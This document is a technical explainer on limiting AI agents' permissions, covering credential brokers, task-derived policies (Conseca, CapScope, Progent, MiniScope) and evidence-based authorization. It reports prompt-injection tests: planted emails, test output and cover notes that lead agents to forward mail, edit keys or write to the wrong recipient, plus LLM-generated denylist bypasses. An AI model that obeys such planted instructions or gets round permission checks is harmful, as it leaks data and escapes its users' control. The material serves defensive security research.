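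Keeping an attacker from copying the key is still useful. Unlike someone with a copy, an attacker who can only steer the agent has to send every request through the broker, which can refuse it, record it or cut the agent off. The company also doesn't have to replace the mail key afterwards, unless the key leaked in some other way.

MiniScope stops the agent from deleting mail if the user has granted only permission to read it. But if the user has granted permission to send mail, MiniScope does not guarantee that messages go to the right person. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and defend it as a compromise between security and the burden on the user. They suggest combining MiniScope with finer checks.

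SUDP would catch the changed recipient if the manager had approved only a message to Alice. But it carries out any correctly displayed operation she approves, including a dangerous one. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend using SUDP alongside monitors and other controls on what an agent may propose. They also leave open how much approval work SUDP would require in realistic use. A standing approval reduces that work, but if it covers "send mail" without naming a recipient, the agent can write to Bob again.

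The result of a permitted request can also expose secrets. SUDP keeps the stored secrets out of what it returns, but a permitted request to read the manager's inbox might return a message containing somebody else's password. A broker that checks results only for its own keys would pass that password to the agent. Yu and colleagues let each company decide what a result may contain.

### One store for many secrets

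A broker also gathers secrets that used to be in separate places, so an intruder who takes it over can reach every system those secrets open.

The benefit of moving keys from agents to a broker depends on how much harder the broker is to break into than the agents' machines. Suppose a company has n agents, each with one key, and an intruder has a yearly probability a of breaking into any given agent's machine. The expected loss is n × a keys a year. If the company moves the keys to a broker with a yearly break-in probability b, the expected loss becomes n × b. With 20 agents, a = 5% and b = 1%, it falls from one key a year to 0.2. The broker reduces the expected loss whenever b is smaller than a, but in this example the company now has a 1% chance each year of losing all 20 keys at once.

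SUDP's designers reply that a thief who copies the custodian's disk gets only encrypted data, because the decryption key comes from a user's passkey. A custodian can also be a program on one user's machine, so a company doesn't have to store everyone's secrets in one place.

Encryption doesn't protect the secrets while the custodian is carrying out an operation. The custodian decrypts the whole store to get the one secret it needs, so an intruder who controls it at that moment can read the others too. Yu and colleagues recommend erasing the keys from memory immediately after each operation and running the custodian on hardware that shields its memory from other software. Standing approvals make immediate erasure harder because the custodian has to keep the unlocking key until the approval expires, which for the manager's weekly report would be the end of March.

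## Deciding which permissions a task needs

A credential broker can block emails to everyone except Alice only if it has a rule that names her. The manager could write that rule herself for one weekly report. But an agent that handles dozens of different tasks a day needs new rules for each one, and whoever writes them has to decide what the task requires before the agent has done it.

### Choosing a plan before choosing permissions

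The permissions a task needs depend on the plan, so the agent should compare plans first. The table applies Zhou and Zhang's condition, A(π) ⊆ G, to the two ways of preparing the report.

| Permission | In the manager's grant (G) | Local plan needs it | Hosted plan needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shared folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read a wider set of records | No | No | Yes |
| Upload records to the analysis service | No | No | Yes |
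| Mail the report to Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the local plan fits within the grant. To use the hosted plan, the agent would have to request the two permissions missing from the grant, A(hosted) \ G.

The condition applies only to plans that would do the job well enough. Zhou and Zhang look for a plan in Π_q(g), the set of candidate plans that meet a quality threshold q for the goal g. Suppose the folder contains a scanned page that the local software can't read. The local plan is still adequate if the manager can do without that page. Otherwise, neither plan works within the grant, and the agent has to request another permission, perhaps to upload that one page. The choice of q matters because an agent that sets it itself could justify almost any permission by aiming for a better report than anyone wanted.

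If several plans fit the grant, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access and disclosure each requires, its cost, and the work it creates for the user. There may be no clearly best plan. One might read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive ones to an outside company, and which is safer depends on the company's policy.

The main methods for turning a task or plan into permission rules differ in what they read first and in what the user has to trust.

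| Method | What it reads | What it produces | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by hand | Nothing about the current task | A fixed list of permitted or forbidden actions | The author of the list |
| Conseca | The request, the tools' documentation and selected context | Conditions on the use of each tool, with reasons | The model that writes the conditions, and the developer who selects the context |
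| CapScope | The request and the names of the project's files | A ceiling for the task and a smaller set of permissions for each agent | The model that drafts the ceiling, and the code that enforces it |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan and the services' lists of permissions | The cheapest set of permissions that covers the plan | The plan, the cost given to each permission, and the session proxy |
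| Progent | The request, the list of tools and, later, the tools' results | Rules for each tool call, revised as the agent works | The model that writes the first rules, and whoever approves additions |

### Rules written by hand

Many coding agents rely on a denylist, a list of forbidden commands. A list that forbids the delete command may not stop a short script that deletes the same files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 denylists taken from GitHub. The testers used a language model to generate ways around each list, then ran them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable.

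Denylists also miss harmful actions that look ordinary. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, planted instructions in small programming projects and compared several ways of limiting the agents. The attack succeeded in 46 of 75 runs with a fixed policy against familiar hazards, such as opening password files, and in 47 with no policy. The planted instructions were to do things like edit a project file, which no general list would forbid.

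Listing what is permitted is safer than listing what is forbidden, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests. Rashidi reports that one system with a strict policy cut attackers' success from 74.6% to 0%. But a fixed list has to suit every task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an office agent 20 tasks under a policy that prohibited all changes. The agent completed none, because every task involved writing something.

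### Rules derived from the task

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, writes a new policy for each request. A language model reads the request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. The model lists the operations the task may use, with conditions on their details and a reason for each. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy, so text the agent reads later can't change the rules.

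With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without a policy. To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That exception is reasonable, but one planted email isn't enough to estimate how often attacks in general would succeed. Writing a policy can also add seconds to each task.

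Conseca's policy-writing model is isolated from untrusted text, which also limits what it can predict. If the manager says "do what Alice's email asks", the model can't see the email and has to guess which permissions the agent will need.

CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues propose, goes further by giving each agent its own permissions. In one of their examples, a coordinating agent has to repair a program. It uses a "runner" to run the tests and a "patcher" to edit the code:

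1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the project's file names. It proposes which files the task may read or change and which commands it may run.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the coordinator delegates a step, it proposes permissions for the agent doing that step. The code removes anything above the ceiling.
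4. The code checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

The runner can run tests but can't edit the program. If the test output contains a planted instruction to replace a security key in the source code, the runner may try to follow it, but its permissions block the edit. A single policy for the whole task would have to permit the edit, because the patcher has to edit files in the same directory.

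Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with the planted text in five different places.

| Permissions | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user may do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One task policy shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
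| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the permissions among the agents. A company that runs a single agent can't do this, so the third row is probably a better guide to what it would gain. The three attacks that got past CapScope were all in an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures to permissions wider than a step needs, or to planted text that influences how the coordinator describes the step.

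CapScope took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agents, but the permission check may explain little of the difference. The agents attempted the planted action in 34 runs, and did so repeatedly in 27 of those. Five runs also reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average, while the median was 208 seconds.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) similarly proposes that a model draft short-lived permissions and that fixed code check them before the agent acts.

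### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan and looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers it. Let T be the operations in the plan and M(s) the operations that permission s allows. A set of permissions F is sufficient if

T ⊆ the union of M(s) for every s in F

If the plan is to read files and send mail, the permissions "files:read" and "mail:send" are sufficient. Replacing "mail:send" with "mail:full" would also work, but it would let the agent delete mail, which the plan doesn't require.

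The permissions that would allow a task can be hard to compare. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. An agent can use either of two permissions to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Neither is strictly smaller, because each allows operations that the other doesn't. A company worried about damage might choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might choose the one that covers fewer services.

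Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and administrative services, and for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's groups of related operations. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the problem may be more or less common for real agents. MiniScope handles such cases by giving each permission a weight and choosing the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. This always produces an answer, but the answer may depend on the choice of weights.

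Letting a language model choose the permissions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Xu offered six leading models a mix of minimal and larger permission sets. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Those measures count operations, changes to data, reachable services and administrative powers.

MiniScope also takes the plan as given, so it can't steer the agent from the hosted plan to the local one.

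### Checking and revising the rules at each call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for deciding separately whether to allow each action, instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. A language model uses the user's request to write rules for which tools the agent may call and the details of each call. Software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule permits.

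Suppose the manager tells the agent to mail the report to the person named in the folder's cover note. The first rules allow the agent to read the folder but not to send mail, because nobody knows the recipient yet. Once the agent has read the note, the policy-writing model proposes adding permission to mail Alice. Progent compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′, and applies the change automatically only if

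calls allowed by P′ ⊆ calls allowed by P

The new policy allows a call that the old one didn't, so someone must approve it. If a planted line leads the model to propose allowing mail to Bob, that change needs approval too. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies, so the wording of the cover note can't affect the comparison.

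Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. The tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and left out two attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks because they use only permissions that the task needs.

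Even a coarse limit on which functions an agent can call can help. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) is named after a small operating-system kernel that lets a program use only the functions it has explicitly received. The paper also used AgentDojo, and found that attacks succeeded in 48% of 747 runs when the agent could call every function, but in 7% when it could call only the functions its task needed. The remaining attacks presumably used functions the task did need, such as sending mail. Stopping those requires checking details like the recipient.

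### How a correct rule gets lost

A correct rule can go unenforced, as with the general mail token described earlier. The manager approves mailing one summary to Alice, but a message to Bob would also pass every check on the token.

Zhou and Zhang state a second condition to rule this out. In words, everything that the controls allow must also be something that the approved policy allows. In symbols,

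α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice. ℰ(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls would allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows.

In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, which is sending this summary to Alice. The general mail token allows that effect, but it also allows sending the summary to Bob or sending Alice a different file. Those effects are outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails even if the agent only sends the summary to Alice. The condition holds if the mail service checks the recipient and the content, or if a broker does so before forwarding the request.

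The condition limits only what the controls allow, so a mail service that rejected every message would also satisfy it. A company has to check separately that the agent can still do its work.

The translation α can also be wrong. If Alice's address is a mailing list that includes Bob, a check that compares addresses will miss the disclosure to Bob. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an "effect contract" describing what it may read, change or send, and to whom. Somebody must keep these contracts up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or inputs.

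Conseca's published example contains a smaller mistake of this kind. The stated reason for one rule is that replies may go only to colleagues, but the rule allows any address containing "@work.com", including "eve@work.com.example.net". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that each rule matches its stated reason.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent may use but don't authorize each call by default. An agent with a mail tool can therefore write to anyone its credential allows.

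### What to ask the manager, and when to ask again

Approval requests are most useful when the agent needs something outside its grant or when the grant is unclear. Zhou and Zhang recommend telling the user what extra access approval would give and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. A request like "Allow report-agent to use mail?" does neither. A better request would be: "Report-agent may already mail this report to Alice. Allow it to send Bob a copy too? If you refuse, only Alice will receive it." Xu recommends showing the approver the alternatives when no single set of permissions is the smallest.

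The answer must also come from someone authorized to give it. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". This restriction makes it hard to plant instructions in the answer, but the workflow would still release the document if the wrong source said "yes".

Users would soon lose patience if an agent asked for approval again at every tool call. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and treating several calls as one decision if they serve the same purpose.

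| What happens next | Ask the manager again? |
|---|---|
| The agent attaches the report in one call and sends it in another | No, both calls carry out her decision |
| The mail service doesn't reply, so the agent repeats the request | No, provided the service can recognize a repeat |
| The company directory lists a new address for Alice | Yes, unless her approval covered changes in the directory |
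| The agent wants to attach the spreadsheet as well | Yes, because she approved only the report |
| Next Friday's report is ready | Yes, unless she approved the whole series |

Rashidi describes a review of 290 reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access and constant approval requests. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite earlier research linking repeated confirmations to fatigue and excessive permissions, and note that smartphone users may grant too much just to use an app. They expect task-specific policies to cause much less fatigue, but didn't test this on users.

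Progent's results suggest that good rules can make careless approval less dangerous. Only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, and the 1.0% attack rate assumes a user who approves all of them, so the policy-writing model must have proposed few harmful additions. Attacks aimed at that model raised the rate only slightly. With a careful reviewer, the rate was zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed how both kinds of user would behave instead of observing real people. Zhu and colleagues also simulated MiniScope's users, and Bouras and colleagues switched approval off, so these tests can't show how often a busy manager would approve the copy to Bob.

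### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

Narrow permissions do cost some finished work. The table gives results without planted instructions, except for CapScope, whose tests all included them.

| Test | Completed without limits | Completed with limits | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope, program repairs | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| Conseca, office tasks | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| aiAuthZ, banking tasks | 100% | 80% | 20 |

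CapScope's loss is four runs out of 75, which could be due to chance. Of its seven failures, two happened because the task's ceiling was too narrow. In two others, the runner found the right correction but the coordinator didn't pass it to the patcher. The other three runs repaired the program but ran out of time.

Conseca's loss also partly reflects the limits of the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks under Conseca and 12.2 under a permissive fixed policy that forbade only deletion. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that both policies blocked some unnecessary steps, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and that their basic agent couldn't find another way. A more capable agent would probably recover more often.

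*aiAuthZ* (2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. Its strict list of permitted payments blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Both of the 2026 models it tested already resisted the planted instructions, so the list made them less useful without lowering the rate of successful attacks. However, the test used only one type of attack and 20 combinations of task and attack per condition. A thief would also request a payment to a new recipient, so this is a good case for asking a person.

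Whether such losses are acceptable depends on what the agent could damage. In the earlier invented example, with 10,000 tasks a year and $20 per stall, a 20-point loss would cost $40,000, far less than the almost $1 million in expected harm that the narrower token prevented.

The objection is strongest against fixed rules that ignore the task, such as the policy under which Tsai and Bagdasarian's agent completed no tasks. Rules fitted to the task prevented much less of the work, and letting an agent request missing permissions should reduce the loss further.

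### Granting access in stages

An agent often can't tell which permissions a task needs until it has done some exploring. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first. The report agent might begin with permission to list the names and types of the files in the folder. It could then see that one is a scanned page, choose a plan that fits the grant, and request any extra permissions separately.

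Xu tested requesting permissions step by step, rather than planning the whole task in advance, on 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables. The step-by-step approach reached the smallest possible set of permissions in 98.8% to 99.5% of them. The agent should also give up permissions it has finished with. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the part of the task that needs it is complete.

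An agent that explores before requesting more access may read planted text first. CapScope avoids this by setting the permission ceiling before exploration, but that ceiling is sometimes wrong. Progent reads first and sends any added permissions for approval. Its policy-writing model also has to decide, before seeing the result of a tool call, whether that call could justify a policy change.

### Permissions that depend on current evidence

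A permission can stop being justified even if the task and the user's wishes stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system, ACCA, that ties an agent's permissions to current evidence that it can use them safely. The user sets an upper limit on the permissions, and within that limit they shrink when the evidence weakens and can grow again when it recovers.

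ACCA counts evidence only if it is valid and applies to the present situation. Suppose the company tested the report agent in November and found that it reliably ignored planted instructions. In December the company replaces the model. The test report is still genuine, but it describes the agent with the old model. ACCA could then let the agent draft reports but not mail them until someone repeats the test. Evidence can also stop applying when only the agent's surroundings change. In Shajari's example, a trading agent tested in normal markets might need smaller limits or human approval during a crash.

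An approved action waiting in a queue needs another check before it runs, because the agent's permissions may have changed. ACCA gives each version of an agent's permissions a number, called an epoch. In Shajari's example, the trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. While the order is in the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. A program that treats the order as already approved would still submit it. ACCA checks the epoch just before the order takes effect, rejects the order as out of date and requires a new decision under the current limit.

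Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading. The software reduced and restored permissions as intended and rejected outdated orders, but this doesn't show that it would prevent harm in practice. A company that adopted it would have to decide which evidence justifies which permissions and record what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody had recorded that the November test depended on the old model, replacing the model would leave the report agent's permissions unchanged.
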